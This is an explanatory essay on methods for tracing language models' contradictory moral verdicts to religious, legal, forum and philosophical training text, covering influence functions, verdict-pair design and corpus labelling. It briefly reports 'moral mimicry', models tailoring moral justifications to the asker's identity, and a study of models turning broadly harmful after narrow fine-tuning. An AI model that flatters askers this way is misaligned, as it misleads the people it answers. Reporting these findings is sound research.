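# Tracing contradictory moral verdicts of language models to their sources in training data

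## The question and the ideas behind it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about moral matters, including scripture, sermons, court opinions, letters to advice forums and academic philosophy. When people ask a model moral questions, it sometimes generates contradictory answers, describing an act as wrong in one conversation and the same act as permissible in another. Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training texts contributed to a particular output, so they can help investigate where the two answers come from.

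Suppose a man promises his dying mother that he will keep the family house, then sells it a year after her funeral. One user describes the sale to a language model in terms of ownership and contract, and the model answers that it was permissible because the house was his and an informal promise gave nobody a claim on it. Another user describes the same sale in terms of honouring one's parents, and the model answers that he did wrong. The claim that the first verdict "comes from" the law in the training text and the second from scripture can mean several things, and on some readings it would be true of almost any model, whatever it had learned.

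Reversals like this are easy to produce. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on moral scenarios with small edits. Changing the point of view from which a scenario was told flipped the verdict more than a fifth of the time, and edits that pushed towards blame or excuse flipped it roughly a tenth of the time. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on two sets of cases. Positive emotion raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, negative emotion lowered them, and the effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments.

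Neither result provides much evidence about the verdicts' sources in the training data. A verdict that flips after a tiny edit may have been close to a tie, and the emotional effect could come from a loose association between cheerful words and approving ones. Anyone who wants to attribute contradictory verdicts to contradictory traditions has to rule out these simpler explanations first.

### MacIntyre's fragments

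The suspicion that moral language is itself divided predates language models. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) illustrates it with an imaginary catastrophe in which rioters destroy laboratories and burn books, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from fragments of books and instruments whose use everyone has forgotten. They argue over relativity and phlogiston, and they use words like "mass" and "specific gravity" fairly consistently, but they lack the theories and practices that gave the words their meaning, and almost nobody notices that what they are doing is no longer science.

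MacIntyre hypothesizes that moral language is in the same condition. Words such as "virtue", "justice" and "duty" once belonged to larger systems of belief and practice. Those systems broke up, in the late Middle Ages and the early modern period according to his prologue to the 2007 edition, but the words stayed in use. He suspects that what remains is "an unharmonious melange of ill-assorted fragments".

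His first evidence is the state of moral debate, which the second chapter illustrates with disputes over war, abortion, and private schools and medicine. In the abortion dispute, one party argues that people have rights over their own bodies and that the embryo is at first part of the mother's body, so the decision is hers, abortion is permissible and the law should allow it. Others argue that people cannot will that their own mothers had aborted them, so they cannot consistently deny others the life they claim for themselves. They therefore reject a general right to abortion but leave open whether the law should forbid it. A third party argues that murder is wrong because it takes innocent life, and that an embryo is an identifiable individual and surely innocent, so abortion is wrong and the law should prohibit it.

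Each argument is valid or can easily be made valid. The parties disagree about their premises, and they have no common standard for weighing a right against a test of consistency or a moral law. MacIntyre calls this conceptual incommensurability. He traces the three premises to Locke, Kant and Aquinas respectively, but warns against taking the list too seriously, since philosophers put into words only part of what whole cultures believe and do. This warning matters when sorting a training corpus, because arguments in the tradition of Aquinas may appear more often in parish newsletters than in philosophy journals.

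He also holds that the conflict occurs within individuals. People who cannot rank the rival premises in public cannot do so in private either, and their own positions must seem to rest on an arbitrary choice. A person who argued from one inheritance on Monday and from another on Tuesday would look much like the model in the example of the house.

MacIntyre considers the objection that moral disputes cannot be settled rationally because emotivism is true, meaning that moral judgments only express the speaker's attitudes. If emotivism is true, such disputes could not be settled rationally in any age, and lost contexts are not needed to explain why they can't be now. He answers that emotivism fails as an account of what moral sentences mean. Its defenders say that "this is good" expresses approval, but when asked what kind, they can only say "moral approval", which is circular. He allows that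 emotivism might still describe how people have come to use moral sentences. The dispute matters a great deal for ethics but rather little for attribution, because either side can accept that the written record contains large bodies of moral text that argue from conflicting premises.

### The inheritance conjecture

Applied to language models, this idea becomes the conjecture that a model trained on divided moral language inherits its divisions. A strand here means a body of training text with a shared moral source or genre, such as scripture or advice forums. According to the conjecture, different wordings of the same case lead the model to use patterns it learned from different strands, and its verdicts conflict because those strands conflict.

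The closest published argument to this idea is in the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). He contrasts morality with subjects like geography, where truths support one another. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a model trained on both a truth and its denial could in principle use other geographical facts to find the error. Queloz argues that truths about values do not support one another in this way. Citing MacIntyre, he describes morality as an accumulation of very different historical traditions, and he observes that models absorb some of the conflicting statements in training text along with the facts. On this view, a model cannot repair contradictions in ethics the way it can in geography.

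Queloz writes as a value pluralist, however, and pluralism does not require separate traditions. Pluralists hold that truthfulness and kindness, or justice and mercy, conflict within one person's outlook. If they are right, a single collection of sermons could supply both verdicts on the house, one from a sermon on loyalty to parents and the other from a sermon on the vanity of possessions. The inheritance conjecture is a stronger claim because it requires opposing verdicts to come from different strands. MacIntyre's picture, in which the fragments are already mixed together, gives some reason to doubt that they will.

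There are at least two more reasons for doubt. First, statistical learners fit averages, so training might remove value conflicts and leave one blended verdict, a worry Queloz takes from Sorensen and colleagues (2024). Second, more capable models changed their judgments less in the emotion experiments, and nothing suggests that they learned from less divided text. If they did not, division in the text cannot by itself determine how often a model contradicts itself, though it might still determine which verdicts are available when it does.

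### How a model learns from text

Whether conflict survives averaging depends on how training works. A model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Queloz gives an example from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which assigned "dog" a probability of 59.49%, "cat" 18.74% and "horse" 0.72% after the words "the best type of pet is a".

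Training begins with random parameters. The program gives the model a passage and takes the probability *p* that the model assigned to the token that came next. It then computes a penalty, or loss, usually −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and the program moves every parameter slightly in that direction. The program repeats this over the whole corpus.

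Two features of the training procedure bear on the conjecture. First, the model always predicts from the preceding words, so it does not need to average a sermon with a legal opinion. A text that opens like a sermon usually continues like one, and a model that keeps the two kinds of text apart will predict both better. This is the main reason to think that moral divisions could survive training. Second, every passage adjusts the same parameters, and the finished model holds no record of which passage changed which parameter. The origin of a verdict therefore has to be estimated. The leading tool for this is the influence function, a formula for how an output would change if one training text counted slightly more or less.

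Developers call this first stage pretraining. The pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a second stage, post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning to predict tokens, but from a much smaller set of exemplary questions and answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. In some variants, AI systems do the grading, sometimes against a written list of principles.

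Post-training complicates the search for sources. A rater who prefers the sympathetic answer about the house in one conversation cannot know that another rater preferred the legalistic answer in another, so post-training could leave an old contradiction in place or add a new one. Still, there is reason to look at pretraining first. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that identified moral categories in a model's internal activity, which suggests that ordinary text prediction can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral teaching. The same review cites evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model fits its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Mimicry could result from divisions inherited from the training data, but a model that had merely learned to agree with people would also give opposite verdicts.

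### Three senses of "source"

The word "attribution" is ambiguous in the same way as "comes from". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the word's meanings with formal tests, three of which matter here. A text can be a source because it contains the same words as the output, because the output follows from what it says, or because the model would have produced something else if trained without it. In the paper's terms, the first two are corroborative attribution and the third is contributive attribution.

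These can identify three different documents. Suppose the model's harsher answer about the house is "He did wrong, because a promise to the dying binds the living."

- The words after "because" appear exactly in a Victorian novel, spoken by a swindler who wants to stop a widow selling her land. The novel matches the wording and gives the verdict no support.
- A philosophy article argues that deathbed promises create real obligations. It shares no phrase with the answer and fully supports it, yet a model retrained without the article would answer exactly as before.
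- A collection of sermons about vows to God mentions neither houses nor deathbeds. A model retrained without the sermons answers that the sale was permissible.

Only the sermons are a source in the third sense, which is the sense needed for the claim that a contradiction in a model comes from a contradiction in its training text. The other two senses would make the claim too easy to confirm. Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborative attributions do not depend on the model, because the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model produced it. A search of a large library will find plenty of scripture that condemns the sale and plenty of law that excuses it. Those results would seem to prove the claim, but they would be the same for a model trained on neither. Matching words has a similar flaw, since an answer to a devotional question tends to resemble devotional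 prose whatever produced the verdict.

Let *D* be the training corpus and *s* one document in it. The comparison is between the model trained on *D* and the model trained on *D* without *s*. Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure the difference. The first is how much the loss on the original answer changes, which existing methods mostly estimate. The second is whether the meaning of the answer changes. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document led the model to say "3,475,000 meters", the loss on the original wording could change a good deal while the claim stayed the same. Similarly, a study of moral verdicts should ignore a shift from "wrong" to "immoral".

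In real systems too, the text that supports a model's statement can differ from the text that caused it. *ContextCite* (2024), which concerns documents placed in a model's prompt and not its training data, describes a model that misreads a fact in a document and states something false. No document supports the statement, but one of them caused it. For training data, the best evidence is in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). The paper compared texts that state a fact with texts that its attribution method ranked as influential, and measured how much further training on each kind raised the probability of the correct answer. The texts that stated the fact raised it much less. The two kinds of text overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer, but they did not coincide even in the largest model. The study tested plain facts, where one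 would expect support and influence to be closest. The gap may well be wider for moral verdicts, which a model could pick up from stories and tone as easily as from explicit judgments.

### How far researchers have taken the test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply influence functions to opposed moral verdicts and sort the influential texts by strand, though several come close. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) links a model's moral answers to training documents, but only by matching phrases, the first sense of "source".

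*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88, across eight policy issues, between the stances in training data and the stances that models express. This is some evidence that models lean the way their training text leans. But eight issues is a small sample, and the study did not test whether removing text changes the models' stances. The correlation also concerns the overall lean of a corpus, whereas the inheritance conjecture is about conflicting text in a corpus leading one model to contradictory verdicts.

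*Assert, don't describe* (2026) does intervene on the training text, by training models on small sets of documents about animal welfare. Moralized, evaluative wording shifted the models' later reasoning more than concrete description of the same scenes. So training text can change moral reasoning through its style as well as its content. This complicates a study of strands, because scripture and law differ in style at least as much as in doctrine, and an apparent effect of religious teaching might be an effect of emphatic prose.

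*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that turn broadly harmful after narrow further training. The authors looked for documents that strongly activate the internal features behind the change. Because the models' training data was not public, they searched an open corpus that probably resembles it. They state that their method does not establish cause. To test cause directly, they would have had to add or filter out such documents during training, which required more computation than they had.

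## Choosing pairs of verdicts that really contradict each other

An attribution method returns a ranked list of documents for any output. Even if two verdicts differ only by chance, or concern slightly different acts, it will return two lists that seem to explain the difference. A tracing study therefore has to start from verdict pairs, meaning two wordings of the same moral case on which the same model reliably gives opposite verdicts. Many of the reversals researchers have reported do not meet this definition.

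### How often a model disagrees with itself

Language models usually pick each word at random, in proportion to its computed probability, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If a model answers "wrong" with probability *p* and "permissible" otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. A reversal between two wordings therefore means little without a measurement of how often the verdict changes when the wording stays the same.

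Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva measured both in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was at fault. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as changing the weather, two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive cue, such as a mention that the narrator's friends took his side. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. In each judgment, the model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Each model also judged the original posts three times, and its most frequent verdict served as the reference.

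Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive cues 10.8% and changes of point of view 24.3%. Running the same post again also changed the verdict, on between 3.9% of posts (GPT-4.1) and 13.4% (DeepSeek V3), so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as mostly noise.

I'm not comparing like with like if I set those two numbers side by side, and neither is anyone else.

The self-disagreement rate counts posts on which three runs did not all match, while the flip rate compares one run with a reference verdict. Three runs have more chances to differ, so if a model is wavering between two verdicts, noise alone would produce flips at roughly a third to two-thirds of the self-disagreement rate. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits, well above its self-disagreement rate of 3.9% even before that rate is scaled down. Trivial edits therefore probably have a small effect of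 their own, and a tracing study should measure noise the same way it measures reversals.

The point-of-view result is clearly larger than noise, but point of view may not explain all of it. The rewrites also removed every trace of the forum, and the instructions changed to match. The model chose among the forum's acronyms for an original post, but among labels such as "Main_At_Fault" for a third-person version. Even on unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, changed 22.5%. In a larger sample of 1,200 texts, verdicts agreed across the structured formats only 67.6% of the time. When the models received a post with no instructions, the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

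When researchers select pairs of verdicts, they have to keep everything around the case fixed, including the instructions, the answer labels and whether the model explains itself first. They should also present the answers in both orders and average the results, because De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that reversing the order of two options flipped 14.3% of a small model's verdicts on difficult dilemmas.

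Many flips are also not contradictions. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, 42% of flips were between two verdicts that both blamed the narrator or both cleared him. The other 58%, about 7% of all judgments of rewritten posts, switched between blaming and clearing him. Flips were also concentrated in close cases. When a model's first verdict was that nobody was at fault, it flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the first verdict blamed the other party. Reversals are easiest to find in close cases, but they are least useful there because almost any small change can alter the verdict.

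### Opposite verdicts on the same act

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tried to rule out disagreement between ethical theories as a source of contradictions. They wrote four scenarios and presented each in the language of three schools: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their outcomes; and virtue ethics, which considers the agent's character. Each school had three wordings per scenario, making 36 prompts. Three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters answered each prompt once. AI agents and human annotators translated the 108 answers into formal logic, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers within the same school.

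The headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from one scenario under one ethical school, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Adding up the tables gives 9 conflicting pairs out of 36 for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics. The rates for the last two are somewhat below the printed averages. The main results include no repeated runs of the same prompt, so we can't tell how many of these conflicts would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same.

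The 78% scenario also shows how a logical conflict can differ from a pair of opposite verdicts. A woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One wording describes the lie as a breach of the duty to be truthful and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as rigid rule-following and asks the same question. A model that answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second would be consistent, because the questions are about opposite acts. In the worked example, neither answer reaches a firm verdict. Nokhiz and colleagues count a conflict because the verdict depends on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other.

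The two verdicts in a pair must therefore answer the same question about the same act, and each answer must be short and unambiguous. A tracing study should still include some pairs whose wordings come from the same tradition, as controls. If a model reverses as readily between these wordings as between wordings from two traditions, the clash between traditions explains less of the reversal than the inheritance conjecture implies.

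People need to judge whether two wordings describe the same case. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites and found the core conflict intact in all of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn, however, that changing the point of view can alter implied intentions or social distance, which may matter morally. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used a stricter procedure in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Five annotators rated 242 pairs of short phrases without knowing each pair's category, and a pair stayed only if at least four agreed with its intended reading. For verdict pairs, readers who have not seen the model's answers could check that both wordings contain the same facts and ask about the same act.

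### The house as a worked example

The sale of the family house will be a running example, with invented numbers. Wording A describes the sale in terms of honouring one's parents, and wording B in terms of ownership and contract. Both contain the same facts and end with the same request to answer "wrong" or "permissible".

A researcher with access to a model's raw output scores can read the probability of each answer directly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added the probabilities of tokens that stood for the same answer, such as versions with and without a leading space, and averaged over both answer orders. Their results also give a reason to keep prompts bare, since unpleasant but irrelevant text, such as a description of a foul smell, lowered one small model's probability of choosing the moral action by more than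 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases.

Suppose this procedure gives "wrong" 0.80 and "permissible" 0.20 under wording A, and 0.25 and 0.75 under wording B. The verdict margin *m* is the log-probability of "wrong" minus the log-probability of "permissible":

*m*(A) = log 0.80 − log 0.20 = +1.39

*m*(B) = log 0.25 − log 0.75 = −1.10

A positive margin favours "wrong", a negative one favours "permissible", and zero is a tie. The attribution has to explain the gap between the two rounded margins, which is 1.39 − (−1.10) = 2.49.

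The margin is necessary because influence functions use derivatives. A tiny change in a model's parameters usually leaves a yes-or-no verdict unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and at the point where the verdict flips, the derivative doesn't exist. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, and handles the same problem by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a difference in log-probability, which changes smoothly.

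The researcher then compares the gap between the two wordings with the noise, by writing perhaps ten light paraphrases of each that keep its substance and measuring the margin for every paraphrase. If paraphrases of A range from +1.0 to +1.8 and paraphrases of B from −1.5 to −0.7, the pair is sound. A pair with margins of +0.2 and −0.2 and the same spread would fail because the two ranges would overlap, even though its verdict also flips. If users normally see an explanation before the verdict, the researcher should also sample complete answers, perhaps fifty per wording, and keep the pair only if the majority verdicts still oppose each other.

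Another problem with choosing the largest gaps is that some will be large partly by luck. Liga and colleagues make the same point about parts of a model, which look more specialised when researchers test them on the examples used to select them. Measuring the gap again on a fresh set of paraphrases gives a fairer estimate. It is also worth keeping some pairs only for testing. Dai and colleagues used one set of sentence pairs to find influential text and a separate set to test whether removing that text changed the model, so a success could not simply reflect quirks of the sentences they had traced.

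### Separating register from verdict

Wordings A and B differ in register, the style and vocabulary typical of a setting, as well as in the verdicts they produce. Wording A might contain words like "honour", "covenant" and "thy mother", while B has "title" and "consideration". If scripture receives high influence scores for A, that may be because A sounds like scripture, and the same texts might have scored just as highly if the model had answered "permissible". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, where documents that merely copied a question's format could badly distort attribution scores.

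Wording can skew the results of other methods in a similar way. Liga and colleagues examined 91 internal features of a small model that had seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "morally". When the researchers changed that word to "typically", the features' average activity fell from 0.150 to 0.007. When they added "morally" to the end of the neutral prompts, activity on those prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096. The features were responding mainly to that word, which the researchers could see only because they varied the word and the content separately.

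The remedy for verdict pairs is to write each verdict in each register. The house example needs two more wordings, again with invented numbers.

| Wording | Register | Consideration it stresses | Probability of "wrong" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Devotional | Honour owed to parents | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| B | Legal | The owner's right to sell | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| C | Devotional | Freedom from attachment to possessions | 0.30 | −0.85 |
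| D | Legal | A promise on which someone relied | 0.75 | +1.10 |

All four wordings state the same facts. The average margin of A and D is 2.22 higher than the average margin of B and C. This crossed gap compares "wrong" with "permissible" while giving each register equal weight on both sides. A document that pushes every devotional wording towards "wrong" affects A and C equally, so its effects cancel.

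Crossing does not remove every effect of style. A collection of sermons might only help the model interpret devotional language, strengthening "wrong" under A and "permissible" under C. These two effects would add up in the crossed gap. The researcher therefore has to check a document's influence on all four margins. A text that supports the verdict "wrong" in any register should push both A and D toward "wrong".

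Writing C and D takes some care, because A and C should share as much devotional vocabulary as possible, so that they differ in what they stress. *Assert, don't describe* took a similar precaution with its test answers, in which the answers for and against animal welfare shared on average 94% of their topic vocabulary. This prevented a model from favouring one side merely because its words were familiar. There is also some evidence that a model's style and doctrine can change independently. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to produce arguments that it rated highly itself, its answers used "must" and "should" much more often under all five ethical theories they assigned, but Kantian vocabulary became less common even in the answers written from a Kantian position.

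For some cases, no devotional wording will get the model to answer "permissible". Dropping these cases would bias the study, because a model whose verdict depends entirely on register is close to what the inheritance conjecture predicts. They belong in a separate group, with a statement that the design cannot be used to distinguish the effect of style from that of moral content in these cases.

### Tracing each verdict or tracing the gap

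Tracing "wrong" under A and "permissible" under B separately, then comparing the two lists of documents, can pick up documents that have nothing to do with the moral question. For instance, a document that teaches the model to give one-word answers raises the probability of both "wrong" and "permissible". Tracing the margin between the two verdicts largely cancels the effect of such documents.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this kind of subtraction on small models whose training text they controlled. They ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence alone, then by that influence minus the influence on an incorrect counterpart, such as "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself". The two rankings were fairly similar for simple facts and two grammatical patterns, but the subtraction was essential to finding the relevant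 text for two other patterns, including the one in this example. This test has not been run on moral verdicts, but "wrong" and "permissible" answer the same question about the same scene, so there is good reason to expect that they share a lot of influence that the subtraction would remove.

The margin also weights confident and less confident verdicts more evenly. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient of an answer's log-probability equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the answer's probability. With only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the verdict margin up to sign. The factor is 0.20 for "wrong" under A, and it would be 0.01 for a verdict with probability 0.99. It doesn't change the order of documents within one list, because it shrinks every score equally. But if a study added log-probability scores across many cases, the most confident verdicts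 would hardly count.

Each margin compares two answers to the same wording. Subtracting margin B from margin A gives the gap between the two wordings. Influence scores are additive, so a document's influence on the gap is its influence on *m*(A) minus its influence on *m*(B). Three invented documents illustrate the effect of this second subtraction.

| Document | Influence on *m*(A) | Influence on *m*(B) | Influence on the gap |
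|---|---|---|---|
| Essay against breaking promises | +0.005 | +0.005 | 0 |
| Sermon on vows | +0.004 | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| Property-law handbook | −0.001 | −0.004 | +0.003 |

The essay would rank first for wording A, but it doesn't explain why the verdicts differ, because it pushes the verdict towards "wrong" under both wordings. The sermon and the handbook contribute equally to the gap, but the sermon mainly strengthens "wrong" under A, while the handbook mainly strengthens "permissible" under B. Gap scores alone would hide this difference, so a study should also report the influence on each margin.

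Subtracting two similar scores makes the result noisy, because it removes most of what the scores share but keeps the errors in both. Before settling on the method in *Assert, don't describe*, Jasmine Brazilek and Harper Dunn tried scoring individual documents in nearly identical pairs, and found that noise dominated the differences. Noise is likely to dominate small gaps between close paraphrases too, which is another reason to choose pairs with wide gaps and to average the scores over many paraphrases and cases.

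## Sorting the training corpus into moral strands

Before a study can attribute one verdict to scripture and another to law, the researchers have to decide which training documents count as scripture and which as law. A workable scheme has four strands and a remainder:

- **Scripture and commentary:** the sacred texts of any religion, sermons, devotional writing, and theology written from within a faith.
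- **Law:** statutes, court opinions and legal commentary.
- **Advice forums:** posts in which people ask strangers what to do or who was at fault, with the replies.
- **Academic philosophy:** articles and books that philosophers write for one another, ideally only those on ethics.
- **The rest:** news, novels, blogs, code and everything else.

The text that fits none of the four strands is by far the largest group, and its novels and blogs are full of moral judgments. A study should score this remainder like any other strand. Otherwise, a verdict learned mainly from novels would seem to come from whichever of the four strands matched it most closely.

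These categories mix subject with form. Law is mostly a subject, an advice forum is a form, and academic philosophy is both. Sorting by subject alone would group a sermon with a sociologist's paper on church attendance.

### Labels by source, address and classifier

The simplest label is the name of the collection that a document came from. The Pile is a training corpus that the research group EleutherAI assembled in 2020 from 22 sources. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes each of them. The FreeLaw component consists of court opinions, because EleutherAI left out dockets and other administrative records. The PhilPapers component contains open-access philosophy papers. Such labels are easy to obtain and rarely wrong about where a text came from, but they can be too broad. PhilPapers covers logic as well as ethics, and the StackExchange component covers a network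 of question-and-answer sites on topics from programming to parenting. None of the 22 sources is a collection of scripture, so the Pile's Bibles and sermons are presumably scattered through its web pages and books.

Source labels are less useful for newer corpora. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens, and web pages make up 76.1%, so the source label for three-quarters of the text is just "web page". Corpora of openly licensed text are an exception because they consist of named collections. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) draws on sources such as scholarly publications, government documents and online discussions. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) provides a licence and a collection name for each document, and a web address for most, but none of its six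 collections is devoted to scripture or moral philosophy.

Another option is to sort pages by web address. A list of Bible sites, court sites and advice forums would label their pages accurately and with little effort, but would miss most of the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found 18,500 domains with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million with fewer in a 200-billion-token sample of web text. Nobody can sort millions of small sites by hand, and a parish newsletter is likely to be on one of them. The method also can't be used on the Pile, which doesn't include web addresses.

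The remaining option is a trained classifier. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is the page's subject, and the format covers its style, purpose and venue. They defined the categories and had a very large language model label about 100,000 pages. They then trained a 140-million-parameter model to imitate it, first on a million rougher labels from a smaller model and then on 80,000 of the better ones. Topic and format were nearly independent, so together they describe a page much better than either does alone. When the researchers had an algorithm group similar pages without any definitions, the groups mostly reflected topic and had little to do with format, so automatic clustering would be a poor way to separate sermons from scholarship about religion.

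WebOrganizer's categories fit the four strands unevenly:

- Scripture and commentary falls under Religion, which also includes spirituality and writing about religion by outsiders.
- Law falls mostly under Crime & Law, but the legislative process belongs to Politics, and financial litigation to Finance & Business. The Legal Notices format sounds relevant but consists of terms of service, privacy policies and the like.
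- Advice forums fall under two formats, Comment Section and Q&A Forum. Adding the topic Social Life, which covers family and relationships, would pick out many of the personal dilemmas.
- Academic philosophy has no category of its own. Philosophy shares the topic Literature with literary criticism and linguistics, and restricting it to the Academic Writing format would still leave in the literary critics.

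A page about whether to sell the family house could end up under Home & Hobbies, which includes real estate. WebOrganizer therefore works best as a first filter, followed by a second classifier trained on the strands.

On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small classifier agreed with it on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. These pages made up 86% of all pages for topic and 79% for format. Agreement is probably lower on ambiguous pages, and these figures don't measure agreement with people.

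*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, offers finer categories. It labels 23.6 billion web pages with a scheme modelled on the Dewey Decimal System used in libraries, in which philosophy and religion each have a top-level class. The company tested the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between its classifier and two commercial language models was 0.88 for the broadest classes, 0.81 at the second level and 0.63 at the third. Dewey's own system separates ethics from the rest of philosophy, and the Bible from the rest of religion, at the second level, so labels about as fine as the four strands look feasible. The kappas are somewhat inflated, though, because each annotator could give two labels and counted as agreeing if one matched.

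The methods work better in combination. Essential AI tested its labelling scheme on 42 mathematics sites that people had vetted. The scheme labelled 98% of the pages on those sites as mathematics, but only 0.5% of all pages. A study of moral strands could run the same test with well-known scripture and court sites, although the pages on such sites are the easy ones to label.

### How much text each strand has

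*Olmix* (2026) gives token counts by topic for DCLM, a large filtered web corpus. Specialised collections, such as *Pile of Law* (2022), are also available for legal text. The table lists the nearest published figures for each strand.

| Strand | Nearest published category | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripture and commentary | Religion, in DCLM | 278 billion tokens | *Olmix* |
| Scripture and commentary | Religion, in a 200-billion-token web corpus | 4.8% | Wettig and colleagues |
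| Law | Crime and Law, in DCLM | 170 billion tokens | *Olmix* |
| Law | Court opinions, in the Pile | 51.15 GiB (6.2%) | Biderman and colleagues |
| Law | Legal and administrative text, in Common Corpus | about 380 billion tokens | Langlais and colleagues |
| Advice forums | Comment sections and Q&A forums on any topic, in the same web corpus | 9.1% | Wettig and colleagues |
| Academic philosophy | PhilPapers, in the Pile | 2.38 GiB (0.3%) | Biderman and colleagues |

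None of these sources gives a figure for scripture itself, for moral philosophy, or for forum posts that ask for moral advice. The King James Bible has roughly 800,000 words, so a thousand complete translations of that length would fill less than 1% of DCLM's religious text. The scripture strand is nearly all commentary, and a study should label scripture and commentary separately to draw conclusions about scripture itself.

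The balance between strands also depends on the corpus. DCLM has about 1.6 times as much religious text as legal text, while the Pile almost certainly has more legal text. If religion makes up 4.8% of the Pile's main web component, that component contains about 11 GiB of religious text, roughly a fifth of the size of the Pile's court opinions, although its books would add more. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) notes that religious text takes up a larger share of web corpora in smaller languages.

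Two corpora from the same crawl can differ because their makers filter for quality in different ways. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular filters to the same text. One, which favours educational pages, raised religion's share from 4.8% to 8.1% and cut that of comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%. The other raised the share of comment sections to 12.4%. A researcher therefore has to measure the size of each strand in the text the model learned from, rather than rely on figures from a similar corpus.

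### Hard cases

Suppose someone on a relationship forum asks whether her brother was wrong to sell their mother's house. One reply quotes "Honour thy father and thy mother" and then adds two paragraphs of practical advice. WebOrganizer labels a page by its most prominent topic, so this one would probably go under Social Life, and the label would not reflect the quotation. A court judgment that quotes John Stuart Mill at length raises the same problem. "Law" is the right label for the document, but if the lines from Mill affected the model's verdict, the study would wrongly attribute their influence to legal writing.

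A sermon on a newspaper's website belongs with scripture and commentary, though an address-based method would label it news, because the strands are defined by moral source and genre, not by host. Reddit's legal advice forums are more debatable. *Pile of Law* includes about 400 MB of their posts as legal text, which makes sense for teaching a model about law. In a study of moral verdicts, they fit better with advice forums, since lay people wrote many of the posts and the form is the same as elsewhere on Reddit. When a choice is this debatable, the researcher can run the analysis both ways and report whether the result changes.

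Text written by language models does not belong to any single strand. A chatbot's essay on the sale of the house might cite Exodus, contract law and Kant in successive paragraphs. Even a chatbot's sermon may blend strands, because the model learned from all of them. Such text needs its own category, but it is difficult to detect, and the HPLT corpus developers acknowledge that they removed only a limited amount. Dates are more reliable evidence. EleutherAI finished collecting the Pile by September 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so the Pile should contain very little model-written text. Post-training data may contain much more, because developers often use models to write it.

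### Documents, passages and several labels at once

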